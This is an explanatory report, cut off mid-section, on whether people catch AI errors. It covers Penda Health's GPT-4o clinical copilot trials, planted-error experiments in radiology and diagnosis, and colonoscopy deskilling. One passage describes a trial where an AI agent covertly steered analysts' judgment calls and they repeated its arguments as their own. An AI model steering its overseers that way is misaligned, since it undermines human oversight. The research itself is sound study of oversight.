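Each time a clinician moves on from one part of the record (the complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines), the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, without the patient's name. In about three seconds, the model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Its instructions summarise clinical guidelines and give examples of what deserves each colour. Green appears as a tick and means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the record,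 which triggers a new check, or leave it as it is.

When an AI proposes and a person checks, the AI's error reaches the patient unless the person notices it. At Penda, the AI checks the clinician, so the clinician's error reaches the patient unless the AI flags it and the clinician accepts the warning. If the AI misses an error, the patient gets the care the clinician would have given anyway, provided the clinician has not become less careful. A wrong warning does harm if the clinician acts on it.

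Clinicians form their own view first in this order, which is the main advantage of cognitive forcing. Some doctors choose it unprompted. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany described working out their own diagnoses before using a language model to challenge them. At Penda, clinicians' judgments are only partly independent of the AI, because its comments on the clinical notes can arrive before they have settled on a diagnosis. Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

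An earlier version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button. Its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, which drew on usage data and input from 42 staff, concluded that overconfident clinicians will underuse a tool that gives advice only on request. The current version therefore checks every visit.

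### The 2025 study

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool, and each patient's group depended on which clinician they saw. The analysis included 57 clinicians with access and 49 without.

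The study's reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups in its tables, 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, so two digits were probably swapped in the tables. The discrepancy is too small to affect the results.

To count errors, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. This implies that the physicians found a treatment error in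 more than half of the visits without the AI and about half of those with it.

Error rates that high suggest the physicians applied a strict standard, and pairs who read the same record agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Because they did not know which clinicians had the AI, their inconsistency would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. A more serious limitation is that they judged the written record, not the visit itself, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more.

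Patients reported no clear benefit. When staff phoned eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour may be a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to go elsewhere for treatment (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%).

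OpenAI paid for the study, chose the 108 physicians, took part in the analysis and reporting, and employed 7 of the 18 authors. It also sells the model the study evaluated.

### Coaching, champions and feedback

For the first month, clinicians often ignored the warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits in which the AI's last comment on any part of the record was still red. It also ran the AI on the other group's visits without showing those clinicians the warnings. The share was 35–40% in both groups at the start, so clinicians with access to the warnings left about as many problems unresolved as those without.

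Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found several causes. The software had become so slow that warnings came late. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. The AI also recommended steps the clinics do not routinely take, such as measuring children's blood pressure.

Penda made the software faster and adjusted the instructions. From March it added what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. A respected clinician at each clinic promoted the tool and coached colleagues, and clinical leaders discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red warning. Penda also sent clinicians their rate of unresolved warnings and their rank among peers. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at about 40% among the others. Visits with the AI took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared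 with 13.0 without it.

Clinicians with the AI made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month, which is compatible with no effect, and 13% fewer afterwards. Coaching may explain the larger reduction, but the software also improved over the same period, and the confidence intervals overlap. Only clinicians with the AI received feedback on their warnings, so the 13% is the combined effect of the AI and the coaching.

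The measure that Penda rewarded is close to an override rate, since an unresolved red warning usually means that the clinician rejected or ignored the AI's advice. Penda had reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound, so lowering the rate probably helped patients. But a clinician whose ranking depends on clearing red warnings has a reason to give in to a wrong one. By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left no red warnings unresolved, which would be ideal only if every warning was right.

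### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, a larger test of patient outcomes began at all 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reported the results in June 2026. This trial deserves more weight than the 2025 study because it measured what happened to patients, followed nearly all of them, and depended less on OpenAI. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

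The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI, enrolled 9,691 patients, and phoned them after 3 and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group each patient was in, decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

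After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw difference, probably because the two groups drew patients from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The NPR report on Michigan Public's site gives a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which is misleading because the raw number of failures was slightly higher with the AI. The trial's estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

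A modest benefit remains possible. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and one of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The control group may also have benefited from the AI, because some of its clinicians had probably already learned from it. Penda's clinicians had been able to use the earlier version since 2024, and half had just spent eleven weeks with the current one.

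The AI did improve the records. When the panel rated 2,000 of them, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the AI. The records improved without the earlier study's incentives, which suggests that coaching did not cause all of the improvement found there. But clinicians with the AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, or to diagnose high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children.

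The trial also tested how well clinicians used their full authority to overrule the AI, and by the panel's standard they mostly used it badly. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if all 284 of those justified responses were among the 805 cases where clinicians did not fully follow the advice, the panel must have faulted at least 521 (65%) of the 805. The panel worked from records and may have missed good reasons for some of these decisions, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

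### False alarms and missing warnings

Njeri finds the AI's recommendations helpful about half the time and says the rest are seldom wrong. Unhelpful warnings still take time to read, and clinicians can start ignoring warnings because of them. One clinician in the 2025 survey complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

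In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to review 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to request the AI's advice. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%) and judged that clinicians had fully or partly adopted the advice in 67 of those cases (58%). Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 62% of all the records, so much of its good advice had no effect.

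The review also shows that the amount of harmful advice found can depend on who checks the AI. Penda's own quality team had audited 100 cases from the same version and found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of the outputs had been harmful by that team's standard, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The physicians probably applied a stricter standard, since they counted minor concerns, which made up 78 of their 115 cases. Penda relied partly on its own audit when it decided to give the tool to half its clinicians.

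Missed warnings are a larger gap. Korom and colleagues compared the physicians' ratings with the AI's final colour for each part of the record, including visits in which the AI ran without showing its output to the clinician.

| Part of the record | Errors when red | Errors when yellow | Errors when green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
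| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours help identify errors in history, diagnosis and treatment, but they had no clear relation to errors in tests. The physicians still found errors in a third of the treatment plans that ended green. Neither the 2025 study nor the trial measured whether clinicians become less careful when they see a green tick, which could make care worse than it would be without the AI.

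The AI can assess only what clinicians write down. It could flag the baby's heart rate because someone had measured and entered it. A warning also has to reach the clinician. During the first month of the 2025 study, a baby with low oxygen levels died after the AI had produced several red warnings, which the clinician may never have seen because the software did not display them reliably. In the comparison group, where clinicians were not shown the AI's feedback, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the AI had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Hiding the feedback lets the study compare care with and without it, but can mean withholding a warning that might have saved someone.

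### Learning to avoid errors, or learning what to write

Some evidence suggests that clinicians learned to avoid errors before any warning appeared. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the AI's first comment on some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at 45–50% among those without it. The share also fell for history-taking alone, so the drop was not just a result of early warnings improving later decisions. If clinicians did become better at the work, this is the opposite of deskilling.

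But clinicians could produce the same fall by learning what turns the light green. By the end of the study, the typical clinical note was about 600 characters long with the AI and 490 without it. The physicians' ratings of the records showed a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors, while ratings by two OpenAI models showed reductions of 21.5% and 19.1%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger reductions may be explained by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. The clinicians had spent weeks adapting their notes to feedback from a similar model.

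Some of the change was in what clinicians did, not only in what they wrote. In an analysis added after the trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient in the AI group, a saving that clinicians could not produce just by writing fuller histories. Running the AI cost 4 cents per patient. To test learning directly, researchers could switch the AI off for clinicians who had used it, send them actors with scripted symptoms, and compare what the clinicians did with what they wrote.

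## Experiments on whether experts catch an AI's mistakes

In these experiments, researchers choose cases whose answers they know, show experts advice that appears to come from an AI, and deliberately make some of it wrong. They therefore know beforehand which advice is wrong, whereas in a clinic or a screening programme they usually have to work this out afterwards. An expert who answers correctly despite wrong advice has caught an error. Researchers have run versions of this design with doctors and teachers and, for the European Commission, with recruiters and lenders.

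If experts do worse with wrong advice than with right advice, the advice influences them, but part of the gap arises because right advice raised their scores. To show that a faulty AI made experts do worse than they would have without AI, researchers also need to measure their unaided performance.

### Wrong advice on mammograms, case reports and heart sounds

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

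Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly only 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%. The table shows these results as overrides.

| Radiologists' experience | Wrong suggestions corrected | Correct suggestions overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% |
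| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% |

The inexperienced readers corrected wrong suggestions about as often as they overruled right ones, so their review was hardly better than overriding at random. This comparison slightly understates their ability to spot errors, because a reader could reject a wrong BI-RADS rating and then choose another wrong one. More experienced readers corrected noticeably more errors but accepted right suggestions at almost the same rate. At these rates, a very experienced radiologist would have corrected five or six of the 12 wrong ratings and changed about five of the 28 right ones to wrong ones. The final ratings would then be about as accurate as those of the AI alone, which was wrong 30% of the time. With a more accurate AI, the same rates would make the final ratings worse than the AI's own.

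Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, the physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The recommendations contained no errors for half the physicians, but for the other half the researchers planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

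*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which one group of physicians received error-free advice from ChatGPT and another received advice with errors planted in half of the recommendations. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. If the second group's error-free recommendations did no harm, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for diagnosis. Both groups used ChatGPT, so the trial did not test whether these physicians would have done better alone.

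*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) did include an unaided comparison. The researchers also tested whether doctors notice that an AI has begun to fail, which MASAI left open. Their 48 participants in Germany, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the AI was malfunctioning.

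The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so every correct answer there was an override. Participants therefore caught 58% of its errors, compared with the 50% expected from guessing randomly between the two possible answers.

Half the participants had to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. These first answers, which measure unaided accuracy, did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. In the last three blocks, participants' final answers were less accurate than their first ones because they sometimes abandoned a correct answer after seeing that the AI disagreed.

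After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 said they had noticed a change. By then the AI had been wrong ten times in a row, but average trust in it had fallen only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. Among participants who answered first, confidence in their own unaided judgment fell sooner than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

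When the AI was right 60% or 50% of the time, the participants' final answers were better than its recommendations. But their final answers were worse than the AI's in the first block and worse than their own unaided answers in the other three, so the combination did not match the better of AI alone and human alone at any level of reliability. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same shortfall on average across a hundred experiments.

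### Good predictions that did not help

An AI that nobody has tampered with can also fail to help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists real chest X-rays and real predictions from CheXpert, an AI trained on about 224,000 such images. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality and recommended whether to follow it up. The experiment varied whether they saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. It measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five senior chest radiologists.

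The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average distance between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average, because improvements in some cases were offset by errors in others. The predictions improved the radiologists' estimates when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. They worsened the estimates when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist, reading alone, would have been confident that there was no abnormality. Clinical history cut the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

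Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They describe a radiologist's updated belief with an equation in log odds:

log(updated odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

A person who combines the two correctly has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to what they already know. The paper defines automation bias as b larger than d, which means the person gives the AI too much weight. The radiologists instead showed automation neglect, with b smaller than d. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, even though both came from the same X-ray.

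An invented example shows how the two mistakes combine. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. On its own, the AI's prediction would triple the odds. But the prediction is based mostly on the same shadow, so it should raise the radiologist's odds by only a fifth, giving a probability of 23%. If the radiologist treats the prediction as independent evidence but gives it half weight (b = 0.5), the odds rise by a factor of √3 and the probability becomes 30%. The radiologist therefore moves too far towards the AI's prediction despite underweighting it.

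Agarwal and colleagues prove that automation neglect alone would do no damage when d is 1. The radiologist would move in the right direction but not far enough, so any change of decision would be an improvement. The harm comes from counting shared evidence twice. These radiologists also already gave the AI too little weight, which complicates the usual advice to trust it less.

The paper proposes a rule that uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist who does not see the prediction, or to a radiologist who does. The best rule minimises the combined cost of diagnostic errors and radiologists' time. Given how radiologists in the study updated on the AI's predictions, this rule sends most cases to the AI alone or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. It would send many more cases to assisted radiologists if they correctly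 combined the AI's predictions with their own evidence.

Dividing cases between the AI and radiologists helps oversight because radiologists who cannot see the AI's prediction cannot defer to it. MASAI also sorted scans by the AI's score, but its radiologists saw the score. The drawback of dividing cases is that nobody reviews the ones the AI decides, and the sorting rule relies on the AI's own confidence. If the AI started making confident mistakes, radiologists would miss them unless they also read a random sample of the AI's cases unaided.

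### How much of the deference is specific to AI

People defer to advice from other people too, so some of what these experiments measure may have little to do with machines. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether the source of the advice matters. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already graded 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. In otherwise identical materials, the researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and half that an AI had.

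When teachers thought the harsh grade came from a colleague, they ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points when they thought it came from an AI. The reported effect of the AI label, a 22% larger gap, comes from a statistical model that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics. The raw averages differ by about 14%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient grade (p = 0.69).

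The label had a smaller effect than seeing any grade at all. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have been three points off. Even with a colleague's grade and a checklist, teachers on average corrected only about half of that error. An organisation that replaced its AI with a human first reader would still have much of this problem.

The asymmetry matters because a harsh error harms the person being judged. Teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, but the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues think teachers may take harshness as a sign of competence. The teachers rated ability after seeing the grade, so this explanation is only suggestive. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade pupils, but they still let its harsh grades stand more often, so general scepticism about AI gave little protection.

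Many expert decisions have no checklist and no single right answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial to find out who makes those decisions when an expert works with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps. The full paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports on 50 analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data. Each used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to estimate whether an advice programme had made farms more productive, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

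The analysis involved four choices on which experts could reasonably differ, such as how to measure productivity. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

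Both options were defensible in these choices, so the trial measures deference and cannot show whether the analysts would have caught a mistake. The analysts may also have been right to let the agent settle some close calls. The agent's influence on the final recommendation is less certain. When the agent openly favoured expanding or ending the programme, the effect on the analysts' recommendations was not statistically significant (17 percentage points, p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

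The analysts' accounts of their own reasoning are the most troubling result for oversight. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Requiring reviewers to document why they agree with an AI is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the analysts in this trial would have presented many of the agent's arguments as their own.

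IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 55% of analyses done without the AI agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. A manager who looked only at the quality of the work would see a large improvement and no sign that the agent had made most of the judgment calls.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Cognitive forcing, which makes people answer before they see the AI's recommendation, is the most intuitive remedy, but it did not work in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This suggests that writing down an answer did little to help people defend it. It is not enough evidence to conclude that cognitive forcing makes oversight worse, because with 24 people in each group, a simple comparison of the two averages gives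 a p-value of about 0.09. Similarly, analysts in Anthropic's trial who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent opposed them than if it agreed.

Cognitive forcing may still be useful for other reasons. Schlicker and colleagues note that it could preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time. It also records the person's judgment before the AI intervenes. A hospital could compare those first answers with the final ones and discover, as the researchers did, that its doctors were abandoning correct diagnoses. This comparison could reveal the malfunction even if no participant noticed it.

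Explanations do not always help people catch an AI's mistakes. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it explained its answers and 37.5% when it gave only a confidence score. The researchers' August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the differences among the four kinds of support were not significant (p = 0.055). In another experiment, 228 experienced evaluators judged entries to an innovation challenge at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that a written rationale made the AI's recommendations more persuasive but did not make the evaluators' decisions more accurate.

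Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, who used a skin-diagnosis AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations could make a wrong diagnosis convincing, but much less convincing to people with clinical training. Explanations can also improve decisions when they complement what a person already knows, though Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people undervalued explanations of this kind. The most likely reason for the mixed results is that an explanation is just more advice from the same source unless the reviewer can check it against something else, such as the scan or the patient.

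The best single result came from showing physicians the AI's uncertainty. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than that of physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

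The traffic light showed the average rating from three language models of different families, rather than a rating from ChatGPT, so it gave the physicians a useful second automated check that could point them to suspicious cases. It may work less well on errors that several models share, and the trial tested the light and the accuracy figure only together. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment also saw the AI's uncertainty, as a probability for each abnormality, and uncertain predictions made them less accurate. A signal to look again is probably easier to use than a probability that readers must combine with their own estimate.

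An overall accuracy figure helps only while it is true. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) had people use an AI to judge which game show contestants were lying. People did worse with a poor AI adviser than on their own, but recovered once they learned how accurate it was. The heart-sound participants, by contrast, still had a figure of 96% in mind as the AI became less accurate. A hospital that displays an accuracy figure therefore has to keep measuring it on its own patients.

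There is little evidence that training helps experts catch an AI's mistakes. The physicians in the first ChatGPT trial had taken a 20-hour course and still followed wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a teaching module based on the Greek experiment, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on AI did not reduce over-reliance. Seeing an AI fail may not be enough either. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. A more promising approach, which these studies did not test, would be for experts to practise on known mistakes of the system they use and learn immediately which ones they missed. Airport officers practise this way with images of weapons projected into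 X-ray scans of bags.

### Differences between the laboratory and practice

The experiments may exaggerate the problem. The AI was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms and half of all the heart sounds, whereas the physicians who reviewed red warnings at Penda's clinics judged only 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate. The participants' mistakes also could not harm a patient.

The high error rate inflates the total damage, because there are more errors to miss. At a 4% error rate, even a reviewer who missed every error would let through only 4 in every 100 outputs. But the high rate probably also leads reviewers to catch a larger share of errors than they would at work, because frequent mistakes give them more reason to be suspicious. Rare mistakes are easy to miss, as bombs are in baggage screening. Most of the heart-sound participants did not notice that the AI was getting worse, even though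 20 of the 40 recommendations they saw were wrong. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 4% would be far harder to notice.

Lower stakes have the opposite effect, since doctors may take more care when they are responsible for a real patient. The best evidence comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who offered some radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on their accuracy and found that it made no significant difference to the results. Their participants were also about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for real patients. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the radiologists' mistakes, though stakes could still have an effect, because a bonus is a much weaker incentive than the prospect of missing a cancer.

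Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. When a researcher reverses the AI's answer on an ordinary case, the doctor has a fair chance of seeing that it is wrong. Real errors are more likely to occur on cases that are also hard for the doctor. In the chest X-ray experiment, the radiologists' unaided estimates were positively correlated with the AI's predictions even among cases with the same reference answer, which suggests that the same images misled both.

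Ordinary working conditions can make an AI's mistakes easier or harder to catch than they are in an experiment. A doctor listening to a heart in a clinic can also examine the patient and order a test, and in the X-ray experiment even a written history improved accuracy. But the doctor may also be tired, interrupted and late for the next appointment, whereas the physicians in the ChatGPT trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and no other patients waiting.

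## Colonoscopy in Poland and the loss of unaided skill

An experiment that lasts an hour or two can show whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes, but not how months of working with the AI affect their ability to catch them. The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the patient's large bowel.

The endoscopist looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Hospitals use it to judge quality because patients whose endoscopists have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate is crude because finding one adenoma counts as much as finding five. It also depends on the patients, since adenomas are more common in men and in older people.

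A single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas, according to an estimate cited in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Some never come into the camera's view, and AI cannot help with those. Others appear on the screen, but the endoscopist does not recognise them. To help the endoscopist notice these, a neural network analyses the live video and draws a green box around anything that looks like a growth. The endoscopist then decides whether the box contains a real growth. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when using AI and 36.7% without it.

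### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such help might weaken the people who receive it. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where engineers automate what they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet taking over when something has gone wrong demands more skill than normal operation.

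Calling a supervisor does not solve the problem if the supervisor is out of practice too. The operator may also miss the failure, because even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Better automation makes the problem worse by giving operators fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. Programmers who leave the coding to AI agents now face a similar problem.

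Colonoscopy is only partly automated. The endoscopist still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout, so by Bainbridge's argument, skill at searching for growths is more likely to decline than skill at handling the instrument.

### Detection before and after the AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a decline at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off automatically by date, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on "off" days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while endoscopists got used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000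 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

| | Before AI | After introduction, AI off | After introduction, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations with an adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences in patients and endoscopists, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Advanced adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, and the number found per examination hardly changed. Endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

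Detection with AI was no higher than it had been before the centres had any AI. Comparing only the table's last two columns would still suggest that AI raised detection by about three points, although that difference could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had made the endoscopists worse at unaided examinations. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used AI.

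### Whether the AI caused the fall

The trial randomised dates rather than endoscopists, and every endoscopist in the later period had used the AI. With no unexposed group for comparison, something else that changed that winter might explain the fall.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a large change that freed the centres to examine more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that endoscopists may have been rushed or tired. This is possible, but the count covers only diagnostic examinations. If these replaced screening examinations, the total workload may have risen much less. The study has no data on how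 long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

The change in patients is at least as serious a problem. The researchers adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones. Zhou notes that the paper does not describe in detail how patients were selected for the comparison. The earlier group contains between 197 and 201 examinations from each centre, which is surprisingly even if the group includes every eligible patient.

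The low detection rate with AI switched on also points to a cause other than deskilling. If the AI helps as much as the trials suggest, the rate with AI should have risen above 28.4%. It was 25.3%, which deskilling alone could explain only if the loss of skill outweighed the AI's entire benefit. Patients with fewer adenomas, or hurried examinations, would lower the rate with or without AI.

The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, a change compatible with no effect. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. The gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that top performers are at the greatest risk. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, regression to the mean, in which a centre with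 an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a rate closer to average in the next.

### Skill or attention

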